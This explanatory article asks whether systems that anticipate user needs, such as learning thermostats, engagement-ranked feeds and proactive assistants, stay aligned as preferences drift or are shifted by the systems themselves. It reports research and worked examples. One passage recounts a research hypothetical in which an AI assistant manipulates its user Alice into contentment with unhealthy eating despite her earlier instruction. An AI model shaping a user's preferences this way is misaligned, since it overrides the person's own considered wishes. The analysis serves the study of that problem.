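# Can a system built to anticipate its users' needs stay aligned with what they want over time?

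## What does it mean for a system to anticipate needs and stay aligned?

An automated system anticipates a need when it predicts what a person will want and acts before the person asks. A learning thermostat warms the bedroom before the alarm goes off, a video feed lines up the next clip while the current one plays, and an AI assistant spots a clash in the calendar and proposes another time. Designers set each system's objective, a quantity to maximise or minimise, before anyone uses it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes the goal of alignment as making AI systems act according to our preferences, "broadly construed". But preferences change, so a system that suits its user in the first week may not in the third year. If it still does, that may be partly because its actions have shaped the user's preferences.

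Several products on sale in 2026 work this way. According to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*, the thermostat revises its heating schedule in response to manual temperature changes and adds energy-saving temperatures based on a phone's location or a motion sensor. Owners can let it apply these revisions automatically, approve them one at a time, or switch the feature off. OpenAI's "dots" are AI assistants launched in September 2026 and opened to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide in December. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company promises that they "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

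### Objectives, proxies and preferences

A designer can only write an objective in terms of things the system can measure. The system can't measure comfort or usefulness, so the designer picks a proxy, a measurable stand-in. For a thermostat, the proxy might be how often people adjust the dial. Carroll and colleagues note that feeds that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a higher score) generally use engagement, such as clicks.

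A reward function is a rule that takes a situation, an action and its result, and returns a score. Training favours whatever way of acting earns the highest total score. Researchers also use the term for people. A user's reward function is the set of scores that person would give to each thing the system does, and Carroll and colleagues treat those scores as depending on the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at the time. The user's reward function is separate from the software's, and only the software's is written down, by its designers.

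Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, give an unusually explicit objective for an assistant that acts unasked. In simplified notation, the system is to maximise

$$\text{expected score} = \text{average of } \sum_t \gamma^t \,(B_t - \lambda I_t)$$

The average is over the ways events might turn out. At each moment t, the user has an unspoken need and the system provides some help, or none. B measures how well the help meets the need, I measures how disruptive a needless or badly timed interruption is, and γ sets how much later moments count relative to earlier ones. The weight λ sets how much intrusion counts against help. Someone new to a job and lost in meetings might want λ close to zero at first and high a year later.

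Sensors can't directly measure a need that the user hasn't voiced, so Xie and colleagues train a model to infer it, using about 102,000 examples from synthetic and real data. A system can infer needs very well even if its weight λ is badly wrong for the user.

Users' revealed preferences are what their behaviour suggests they want, and their stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. ChatGPT Pulse, a daily feed of personalised research that OpenAI has since retired, drew on both. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists past chats, thumbs up or down, and typed requests for the next day's topics among the feed's signals. The page also treats strong engagement with another feature, scheduled tasks, as "showing that people value having a dedicated place for proactive work". That may well be right, but engagement can be a poor proxy for what people value, since they engage with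 plenty of things they would be happier without.

### Three ways of coming apart in one household

Suppose that a family installs a thermostat in October. Ana and Tom go out to work, their son goes to school, and Tom's mother Ruth, who is 78, spends most of the day at home. The thermostat's objective is to minimise energy cost plus a penalty for discomfort. For a weekday at temperature T, in euros, the designers have written it as

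$$\text{cost}(T) = 0.80\,T + 0.20\,(21 - T)^2$$

Each extra degree costs €0.80 in energy. The designers took 21°C as comfortable, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance below it. The sum of the energy bill and the penalty is lowest at 19°C, where the penalty is €0.80. Heating to 20°C would cut the penalty by €0.60 but add €0.80 to the bill, and dropping to 18°C would save €0.80 on the bill but add €1.00 to the penalty. So from Monday to Friday the house cools to 19°C before the family leaves, without anyone asking.

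This is about right for Ana and Tom, who are out all day, but wrong for Ruth, who sits still and feels the cold. She would set the weight on discomfort at 0.80 instead of 0.20, which would move the minimum to 20.5°C. The difference between the objective and what the user wants at the moment of use is the *proxy gap*. Ruth's existed from the first day, before her life or tastes had changed.

In January Tom begins to work at home. He now sits at a desk there for eight hours instead of just having breakfast before he runs for the bus, so he weighs discomfort at 0.40, which gives 20°C. This change came from his employer's decision, not from the thermostat. *Preference drift* is a change in what a user wants that the system had no part in. Google advises Nest owners whose routine changes significantly to clear what the thermostat has learned, which permanently erases the learned temperature preferences.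 OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* warned users that they might get tips for a project they had already completed. Clearing old data helps if the system's record of the user is outdated. It would not help Ruth in the invented household, because the weight of 0.20 is in the objective and not in the learned schedule.

By March, after a winter at 19°C, the family no longer minds the temperature. Ruth wears a second cardigan and says the room is fine. Tom finds other people's houses stuffy. Either of them would now set the weight on discomfort at 0.20. This is an *induced preference shift*, a change that the system's own actions cause in what users want.

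| | Thermostat's setting | What the person would choose | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, October | 19°C | 20.5°C | The penalty never fitted her |
| Tom, January | 19°C | 20°C | His working life changed |
| Ruth and Tom, March | 19°C | 19°C | No difference left, after a winter at 19°C |

People's tastes shifted even though the thermostat's formula covers only one day at a time and has no term for how tastes develop. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of changing rewards to study a further question, whether a system can score higher on its objective by causing such shifts.

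### Is the last case alignment?

In March the thermostat does what everyone in the house wants. If alignment means that a system's actions match its users' present wishes, the thermostat is aligned, and better aligned than it was in October. There is a fair case for this view. People get used to new towns and new glasses, and nobody calls their later contentment fake. The heating bill is lower than it would have been, and Ruth is the best authority on whether she feels cold.

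However, the gap closed because people's preferences changed. The formula is the same one that didn't give Ruth what she wanted in October. Nobody asked her then whether she was willing to spend a winter getting used to 19°C. She might not have minded, or she might have refused. If we test only whether the system matches what users want in March, we would also pass a system that wore its users down until they stopped wanting anything else.

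Carroll and colleagues give a harsher version of the same difficulty. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's objective is her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises that more than nagging her about vegetables does. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied. She endorses the assistant's influence, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might have found the outcome horrifying. It is easy to side with the earlier Alice partly because of the damage to her health, which is a reason from outside her preferences. That kind of reason applies much less to a living room at 19°C.

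Carroll and colleagues point out that telling a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. If the thermostat were a reading lamp that dimmed at ten each night, and the family came to like going to bed earlier, their preferences would change in the same pattern, but far fewer people would object. So these judgements must depend on more than the match between system and user. The means of the change seem to matter, as does whether the person would have agreed to it beforehand, but how much weight each should get is unsettled, and so is the household's case.

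### Why accurate prediction is not enough

A natural reply is that better forecasts would solve these problems, because the thermostat would surely serve each person if it could predict their behaviour perfectly.

Even if the thermostat predicted perfectly that Ruth would be in her chair at two o'clock, cold and annoyed, the formula would still yield 19°C, because with a weight of 0.20 her discomfort counts for less than the heating. Forecasts predict what will happen under each setting, but the objective ranks those outcomes, so a better forecast can't correct an error in the objective.

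The forecast also predicts what people do, which may differ from what they want. By February nobody in the house touches the dial, and a model that predicts "no adjustment tomorrow" is right every day. Ruth may be content, or she may be unable to read the display, or Tom may have given up arguing with Ana about the bill. The record is the same in each case. People also become easier to predict as they settle into habits that the system has encouraged, so we should expect accuracy to rise during an induced shift as well as during good service.

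Suppose engineers take the quiet winter as proof that the family now finds 19°C comfortable, and replace 21 with 19 in the formula. The minimum then drops to 17°C. If Ruth and Tom still find 21°C comfortable, and what changed was how much they mind being a little cold, the new setting is two degrees too low for everyone. Both explanations predict the same behaviour at 19°C, so telling them apart requires trying another temperature or asking the family.

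### What would count as evidence

The first evidence to check is when and how often users override the system by manually reversing an automatic action. Repeated overrides at the same hour, month after month, are strong evidence against alignment. A burst that follows a change in someone's life and fades because the schedule has caught up suggests that the system is adapting well. Having no overrides is a good sign only if people know how to override and find it easy. Overrides are often also used as training data, which makes them harder to interpret. Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule* tells owners who dislike a temperature that they can turn the ring a few times until the thermostat learns, so complaints and deliberate teaching look the same in the log. The approval mode on the newer Nest is more informative because each suggestion an owner rejects marks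 a wrong prediction before the house has gone cold.

Asking people how satisfied they are reveals things that their use of the dial doesn't, such as Ruth's resignation in February, provided that someone asks Ruth and not only the person who pays for the heating. But a single survey in March can't distinguish a family that grew satisfied with the thermostat from one that it suited from the beginning. Surveys in October, January and March would show the dip and the recovery. Asking about the change itself ("Are you glad that you got used to this?") addresses the disputed point more directly than asking for another score out of ten.

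Regret means looking back and wishing the system had acted differently. It can reveal a problem even when the system pleased its users at every step, as when someone enjoys a feed each evening but regrets the year spent on it. A lack of regret is weaker evidence, because the system helped shape the person looking back, as it did with Final Alice, who has no regrets. One partial remedy is to give people back control for a few weeks and see what they choose. If Ruth gradually raises the temperature to 20.5°C, she was less content in March than she sounded.

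None of these separates drift from an induced shift. Doing that requires a comparison with people who lack the system. Suppose thirty of sixty similar households, chosen at random, get the thermostat in October and the rest get it a year later. If both groups accept 19°C by March, something they share, such as higher gas prices, probably caused the change. If only the households with the thermostat accept it while the others still want 20°C or more, the thermostat is the likely cause. The comparison needs a measure of what both groups wanted before installation, to check that they started alike, and enough households that a few people like Ruth in one group don't produce the result by chance. Even if the comparison identifies the cause, the family as they were in October might still object to the change.

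## Why does what people do mislead a system about what they want?

A social media feed records every tap, pause and swipe. Engineers rely on that record because there are far too many posts for people to sort by hand. Twitter (now X) users write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. An aim like "keep people entertained" is too vague to determine which post should come next, so the software predicts which posts each user is most likely to click, answer or linger on and puts those at the top. This treats engagement as a revealed preference, on the assumption that someone who watched a video to the end wanted to see it.

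*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this inference would mislead even a company that cared only about its users' happiness. It compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and, meaning well, refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the empty bowl looks the same in both cases. The host could refill a bowl of salad with much less worry.

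### Two selves, one user

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves, one impulsive and one deliberate, who share control of a session. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and the impulsive self reacts first to each. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, as with food that makes people reach for another piece.

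While the deliberate self is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item it stays interested with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. W is the value the user could have got from spending the same time elsewhere. The deliberate self also chooses whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self tends to behave.

A session therefore has a part that the user wants and a part that the user is merely stuck in. The wanted part lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v−W. After that the user stays until an item fails to appeal to impulse, which takes another p/(1−p) items on average, and each of those costs W. Adding the two parts gives

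$$\text{average session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{average net gain} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net gain would be negative, the deliberate self stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Moreishness makes the session longer and the user worse off. The company can measure the session's length but not how much the user gained from it. If p is zero and the value of the items stays the same, a longer session means the user's interest lasted longer, so the company is right to treat it as a good sign. If p is above zero, a longer session might mean either that the content held the user's interest or that it was hard to put down, and the company can't tell which from the record of that session.

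### A worked example

Suppose Maya looks at her phone before bed. Each item takes a minute, and a minute spent on her novel instead is worth 1 to her. Feed A shows cooking videos worth 2 each, and she stops after five. Her net gain is 5 × (2 − 1) = 5.

Feed B shows clips of strangers arguing, worth 0.5 each to Maya. After every clip, impulse makes her watch another with probability 0.9, so a session averages 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 clips. Her net gain is 10 × (0.5 − 1) = −5. A company that ranks the feeds by minutes watched will choose B, because Maya spends twice as long on it. This example could understate her loss, because it assumes every clip keeps its value. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, if Maya had had enough after the first clip, the other nine would be worth nothing and she would lose 9.5.

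Suppose Maya knows this about herself, so she doesn't open feed B. The company records five minutes for A and zero for B, and ranks A higher. Her foresight corrects the ranking only if the company counts people who stay away. If it averages only over those who opened the app that evening, it leaves Maya out, and the users who haven't yet learned to avoid B still make it look like the better feed.

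Foresight helps Maya less when a feed is both good and hard to leave. In the cooking example, each video is still worth 2 to her, and her interest lasts five videos on average (q = 0.8). The company then makes the videos more moreish, perhaps by ending each one just before the dish comes out of the oven.

| Moreishness p | Average session | Maya's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 minutes | 4 |
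| 0.8 | 9 minutes | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 minutes | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 minutes: she stays away | 0 (she would lose 4) |

The company sees every change down to the fourth row as an improvement, but then one of its most engaged users deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a gain of exactly zero. Even a user with perfect foresight can therefore end up no better off than without the app.

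### When engagement is a good guide

Videos that are hard to stop watching are often more enjoyable too, so gripping content isn't necessarily bad for people. Suppose the value of each cooking video rose from 2 towards 3 as the videos became harder to stop watching. Maya's gain would then climb from 5 to about 6.5 when p reached 0.55, and it would fall to zero only at about 0.9. Up to 0.55, a company that pursued longer sessions would also make her better off.

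Engagement can also mislead a system when the user isn't acting on impulse. Suppose Maya's tap is leaking. A two-minute video that solves the problem is worth 6 a minute to her, for a net gain of 10. A ten-minute series that solves it slowly is worth 1.5 a minute, for a net gain of 5. If the site offers only the series, she watches it attentively and by choice, and the site records five times the engagement it would have recorded for the video. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer at a lower value per item.

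Engagement is therefore a sound proxy when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is worth roughly the same. For example, suppose that no item has more than a 0.05 probability of hooking Maya, that every item's average value is within 0.05 of 2, and that her best possible session lasts five minutes. Then choosing the feed with the longest sessions reduces her gain of around 5 by at most about 0.6.

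A company has to infer p, q and v for its content from indirect evidence. It can ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If Maya wanted five minutes and spent nine, the extra four imply a moreishness of 0.8. It can also track how many people open the app. If that number falls while sessions lengthen, the content is probably closer to chips than to salad. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest inserting reminders to take a break. If one item in ten is a reminder that neither hooks nor satisfies her, Maya's nine-minute session shrinks to about eight minutes and her gain rises from 1 to about 1.9. If the content had no moreishness, the same reminders would only get in her way, and her gain would fall from 5 to about 4.4.

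All of this is theoretical. The model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's actual ones. It also assumes that users don't change, so it leaves out habits that build up over months. The model can show that engagement may mislead a system, but how often this happens on a real platform has to be measured.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking was about to show them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through both sets in shuffled order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted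 to be shown tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

People choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Comparing the ranked list with the newest-first list therefore comes closer to isolating what the ranking added.

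When asked directly, participants rated the ranking's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between users. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. In the preprint of the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) also give the raw averages, on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes". The overall average was 0.507 for the newest tweets and 0.526 for the ranking's tweets. For political tweets, the average was 0.519 for the newest and 0.465 for the ranking's.

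These differences are small, and people on the whole wanted the tweets in both lists. But the engagement ranking uses a great deal of data about each user, and by users' own account it barely did better than sorting by time, which makes no predictions about them. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that relied on that measure would have seen a clear success.

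The tone of the feed changed much more. Authors expressed more anger in the tweets that the ranking selected, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and readers felt angrier by 0.27. The share of tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies rose from about 9% to about 12%, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations. Participants thought worse of the other side after reading the selected tweets. They also reported feeling slightly happier, so the ranking seems to have heightened emotions in general, not only anger.

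An earlier paper, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021), helps to explain the hostility. It found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, so software that ranks posts by predicted sharing will tend to promote them. Whether people share them on impulse is harder to say. Milli and colleagues showed that engagement and stated preference differ, as the two-selves model predicts, but they did not observe whether impulse caused the difference.

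They also tested a third timeline, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own timeline. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

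This re-ranking was exploratory, and the pool of tweets was tiny. The engagement algorithm had supplied about half of them, so the pool may have lacked courteous tweets from the other side, even for readers who would have welcomed them. The researchers broke ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the tilt towards the reader's own side. The newest-first list was an imperfect baseline, since Twitter's recommendations had influenced whom people followed. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users at large, and the survey captured their feeds only at single moments, so it doesn't show whether the feelings lasted.

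### Twenty young adults build a news feed

Rating tweets one at a time is an odd way for people to say what they want from a whole feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had people put feeds together themselves. Their final sample was small, with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24.

In a first survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they would like in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but showed no such preference while scrolling.

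In an interview some days later, each participant chose one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old and a young conservative) and built that person a news feed from 15 real Facebook posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds, along with random feeds made from the same posts, to a feed that ranked the posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than the random ones did, by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

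These people tended to rank the posts with the most reactions lower in their own feeds. If engagement were even a noisy sign of what they valued, their feeds should have resembled the popular one at least slightly more than chance. Their top choices came from more trustworthy sources, and most of them found their own feeds more satisfying.

The study doesn't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers left out four people who had none. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet, since someone only had to give low-quality news no more than one coin in ten and interact with it during a minute of scrolling, in either order. The comparison feed reflected the reactions of everyone on Facebook, not those of the participant or the invented reader, so the result concerns the difference between what 20 people thought a reader ought to see and what was popular. The coins and the minute of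 scrolling more directly address the narrower question of how far each person's clicks differ from their own values.

### Is behaviour more honest than a survey?

Many economists would take the opposite view. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, the convention in economics is to trust choices over answers, because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear, and because what they say may not predict what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of language models that borrows the distinction, describes stated preferences as tending to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses. Someone can say in a survey that they want more foreign news without giving anything up, but if they spend an hour that evening watching football highlights, they give up time they could have spent watching foreign news.

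What people do is sometimes a better guide to what they want than what they say. Suppose Maya tells her video service in a survey that she wants documentaries. She has saved forty of them, but after a long shift she watches a sitcom. She needs it because she is tired, and the service hasn't hooked her. If the company relied on her survey answer and recommended a documentary every evening, she would close the app. Her answer may describe only the person she would like to be when she has more energy, rather than a considered preference.

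Kim and colleagues found other ways a stated preference can fail. Two of their participants wanted to build an educational and trustworthy feed but couldn't tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones, so they ended up with something close to the engagement ranking. Another two produced similar feeds on purpose, because they reasoned as a company would. One participant remarked that many users have no strong preference, and another that people might feel liberal one day and something else the next. Kim and colleagues used invented readers partly to stop participants from making themselves look good, but people may choose feeds for others that they would never read themselves.

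What people say they want also depends on how they are asked. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by people's own ratings, the list had fewer tweets from political opponents. When Kim and colleagues asked participants for a whole feed, they kept about as wide a political mix as the engagement feed had, and many named balance as a goal. The second result may be partly due to the number of independents in the sample and to the researchers having balanced the pool of posts in advance. Still, people could plausibly favour balance in general but reject it when judging individual tweets. A designer who wants to use stated preferences therefore also has to choose between preferences about single posts and preferences about the whole feed.

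What people do can also mislead a system about what they want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X professed with the values expressed in posts around them. The study used a language model to label the posts and measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings match and −1 that they are reversed.

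| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 for Democrats, 0.22 for Republicans |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 for Democrats, 0.28 for Republicans |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 for Democrats, 0.06 for Republicans |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.15 |

When people follow, like or repost something, their behaviour agrees fairly well with what they say about themselves. Replies are the exception, but X's ranking may give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts, which draw more replies. They stress that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. The evidence on replies is also thin, because the labelled likes,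 reposts and replies came from only 149 people, and few were replies.

If the explanation holds, the two-selves model leaves out a cause of error. A person who replies to a politician in order to argue may be acting deliberately and expressing a real objection, which the software treats as a request for more. One of the young adults in the study by Kim and colleagues similarly described getting a flood of conspiracy posts after liking just one. Accounting for people's impulses wouldn't fix this, but accounting for what a particular action means might.

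Even when a system reads behaviour correctly, it learns only how people chose among the options they had. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), an economics paper, says one advantage of surveys is that researchers can ask about situations that have never existed, while observed choices have the advantage of being real. Maya's viewing log can't show whether she would have preferred a feed that nobody has built.

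There is also some evidence that survey answers reflect more than how people wish to appear. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many companies already predict how users would answer questions about individual posts, and that using these predictions in ranking can improve retention, the rate at which users keep coming back. If the answers only reflected how people wished to appear, it is hard to see why using them would improve retention. However, this evidence is the experts' shared judgement rather than a published experiment.

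Answers will always be scarcer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them mainly as a check. The company would ask a sample of users how they feel about the time they just spent, identify the kinds of content for which longer sessions go with happier users, and rely on engagement only for those. That would probably be enough for Maya's cooking videos and clips of arguments. The documentaries are harder because she never opens them, so she has no session to rate. The company could put a documentary at the top of her feed on a few evenings and a sitcom on others, then ask her the next morning whether she was glad about what she watched.

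## What happened in homes that learned their occupants' habits?

A learning thermostat gets much less data about its users than a video service does. People may adjust it only a few times a week, and when one person does, the temperature changes for everyone in the room. Since the 1990s, researchers have installed learning controllers in real buildings and recorded what the controllers learned and how the occupants reacted.

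### Putting a price on discomfort

Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, used his own home near Boulder to test whether a house could program itself. His Adaptive House had more than 75 sensors, and its software controlled the heating, lighting, ventilation and hot water. Mozer writes in *The Neural Network House* that the software was meant to meet the occupants' needs before they touched a control, and to save energy.

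Either aim would be easy alone. The house could stay at 70°F (21°C) all day, or every device could stay off. To pursue both, the software looks for the way of acting that minimises

$$J = \text{expected long-run average of } \big[\,d(x_t) + e(u_t)\,\big]$$

Here x is the state of the house at time t, u is what the software does, such as switching on the furnace, e is the energy cost of doing it, and d is the cost of any discomfort. The software treats overrides as the sign of discomfort. If someone turns up a light, it assigns a cost to the setting it had chosen and becomes less likely to choose that setting again. Mozer decided against training the software just to copy the occupants' settings, because that would ignore energy costs.

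To add the two costs together, Mozer had to express discomfort in dollars. One of his methods estimates how much work a person would lose by trying to work in a cold house, and multiplies that by the person's pay. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat*, give the formula for heating. In simplified notation, an hour at home at temperature T costs

$$\frac{wL}{24} \times \frac{\max(0,\ |22.5 - T| - 1)^2}{25} \text{ dollars}$$

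The occupant wants 22.5°C and doesn't mind being one degree off. The hourly wage w is $28, and L is the number of working hours lost in a full day at 5°C below the wanted temperature. Mozer and colleagues tried values of L from 1 to 3. With L at 1, an hour at 17.5°C costs about $0.75 in lost work, slightly more than the $0.71 it cost to run the furnace for an hour. With L at 3, it costs about $2.24. When the house is empty, the lost-work cost is zero at any temperature.

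Wages are an odd way to measure comfort. Ruth, the 78-year-old in the invented household, earns nothing, so her discomfort would cost nothing and the furnace would never come on for her. Mozer's other method adjusts the conversion over several months based on how much the occupants are willing to pay for gas and electricity. That would count Ruth's discomfort if she paid the bill, but a poor household would seem to mind the cold less than a rich one. Neither problem would have shown up in Mozer's data, which came from a single resident.

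The heating controller also had to predict when someone would be at home. Every ten minutes it compared possible sequences of furnace decisions over a planning horizon of 12 steps, or two hours, and carried out only the first step of the cheapest sequence. Mozer and colleagues tested it in a simulation, using eight months of the resident's real comings and goings. With L at 1, energy and discomfort together cost $6.77 a day, compared with $7.49 for heating that reacted to the resident's arrival, $7.85 for a constant temperature, and $8.12 for a conventional timed programme.

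People often told the researchers that their own lives were too irregular to predict, but even a very variable schedule was regular enough to be useful. Someone who isn't home at three in the morning, for example, probably won't be home at four. The simulation assumed that the resident always wanted 22.5°C and scored the results with the controller's own discomfort formula. It could therefore show the value of predicting when people are home, but not whether the formula matched what they wanted.

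### When nobody complains

Mozer tested the lighting controller in the house itself. The first time someone entered a room, it left the light off. If the person switched the light on, the controller chose the dimmest setting on the next visit, and it went brighter each time the person turned the light up. It found an acceptable level within three or four visits. To save energy, it occasionally tried a setting dimmer than the one it rated best. If nobody objected, it raised its rating of the dimmer setting, which eventually became the normal one.

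This is an easy way to find the least light that a person will put up with. But the person may have left the light alone because they were carrying shopping, or because they had slowly got used to reading in poor light, which would be an induced preference shift. The software would record either case as a successful saving. Neither of Mozer's papers reports whether his own tastes changed in this way. Yang and Newman, in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, report his conclusion from the project that an adaptive house has to "educate" its occupants about how it works so that they can act sensibly when it fails.

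Yang and Newman interviewed a woman who had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than adjust the air conditioning. Her override log would have looked like a satisfied customer's. After she got a thermostat she could control from her phone, she began changing the temperature, so in her case more overrides were a sign of better service.

### Does learning make automation more acceptable?

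The best evidence in favour of learning comes from offices. Guillemin (2003), in *Using Genetic Algorithms to Take into Account User Wishes*, compared three ways of controlling blinds, lights and heating in 14 rooms with 23 users at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. One was manual, one was automatic with fixed rules, and one was automatic but treated each manual change as a wish and adjusted its rules daily to fit. The rooms switched systems each month in a random order, and Guillemin didn't tell the users which system they had. He planned to test all three in every room in summer, autumn and winter, but had to discard November's data because the software kept crashing.

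| | Manual | Automatic, fixed rules | Automatic, learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used per square metre per month | 11.6 MJ | 8.5 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Wanted manual control back after two weeks | – | 20.5% | 12.8% |
| Wanted manual control back after four weeks | – | 25.0% | 4.8% |
| Agreed that the system went against their wishes | – | 43% | 27% |

Automatic control used about 26% less energy than manual control whether or not the system learned, although Guillemin had expected learning to reduce the saving. When he let people choose a system to keep at the end of the trial, 21 chose the one that learned and two chose manual control.

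The drop from 25% to 5% is large, but it represents only ten rejections out of 40 questionnaires and two out of 42. The same people answered in different seasons, so these aren't 82 independent opinions. The building housed the laboratory where Guillemin was writing his thesis, and he thanks its members for answering his questionnaires. Colleagues who study buildings for a living may be more patient with an experimental blind than other people would be.

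It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning. The fixed system aimed for a light level of 400 lux, while the learning system's target averaged about 165 lux in summer and 195 in winter. Its users overrode the lights less often, but Guillemin attributes this to the lower target and found no sign that overrides fell during the month. A fixed system with a dimmer target might have done as well. Users noticed no difference in the heating. The blinds provide better evidence of learning. In winter and summer, people with the learning system moved the upper blinds clearly less often in the second half of the month. In autumn they didn't, probably because Guillemin had written rules for summer and winter but none for spring or autumn.

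A month may also have been too short. Guillemin thought that a longer trial might reduce the rejection rate below 5%, or that the learning might become unstable and undo the gains.

A trial in British homes found no measurable benefit. Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, gave 30 households one of three thermostats for four weeks in February and March 2015. The price of heating energy changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p. Each household started with £100 and kept whatever it didn't spend on heating.

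With the manual thermostat, people used sliders to set the temperature they wanted at each price. The two learning thermostats inferred these preferences from the temperatures people chose as prices changed. The "direct" version treated each button press as evidence about the user's preferences, so it could take several presses to move the target by half a degree. The "indirect" version gave people the temperature they asked for, but after an hour it returned to the one it had learned for the current price.

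Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the three groups in how people used the thermostats, the temperatures they chose or the money they saved. The study could have missed an effect of learning, because each group had only ten households and habits varied greatly within groups. For example, the manual users changed the target temperature from the home page an average of 37 times, with a standard deviation of 53.

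The British study was also a tougher test of learning than the Lausanne one. The Lausanne study compared learning with rules somebody else had written, while the British manual thermostat let people write their own. Nearly everyone interviewed found all three British versions easy to use. People who can easily set what they want at each price may not gain much from a thermostat that predicts it.

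### The visitor who liked it cool

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 households about it between February and September 2012, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The thermostat took about a week to turn people's manual changes into a schedule, and it kept revising the schedule as they made more. If its motion sensor detected no movement for about two hours, it treated the house as empty and switched to an energy-saving temperature.

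One man said in February that his Nest worked well and seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The Nest then treated the cooler setting as something they wanted every day. He said that he had lost control over it and that it went only by the time of day, though his family didn't keep to a fixed schedule.

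When someone changes the temperature for a visitor, the thermostat receives the same signal as when someone forms a new habit. Waiting helps to tell them apart, but waiting has a cost. Suppose that in homes like Ana's, four in five sudden changes to the evening temperature are for a visitor and one in five begins a lasting habit. Suppose also that a visit has a 20% chance of ending each day, and that new habits don't end. If Ana chooses the new temperature on the first evening and on n evenings after it, then

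$$\text{odds that she has a visitor} = 4 \times 0.8^{\,n}$$

The odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of a visitor. They still slightly favor a visitor after six more evenings, and fall to about 0.84 to 1 after the seventh. If Ana's habits have changed, a thermostat that waits until then makes her correct it by hand for a week. One that adopts the new temperature after the first evening is wrong four times in five. Data from more homes could improve the estimates of 4 and 0.8, but the thermostat would still have to wait to detect which kind of change Ana had made.

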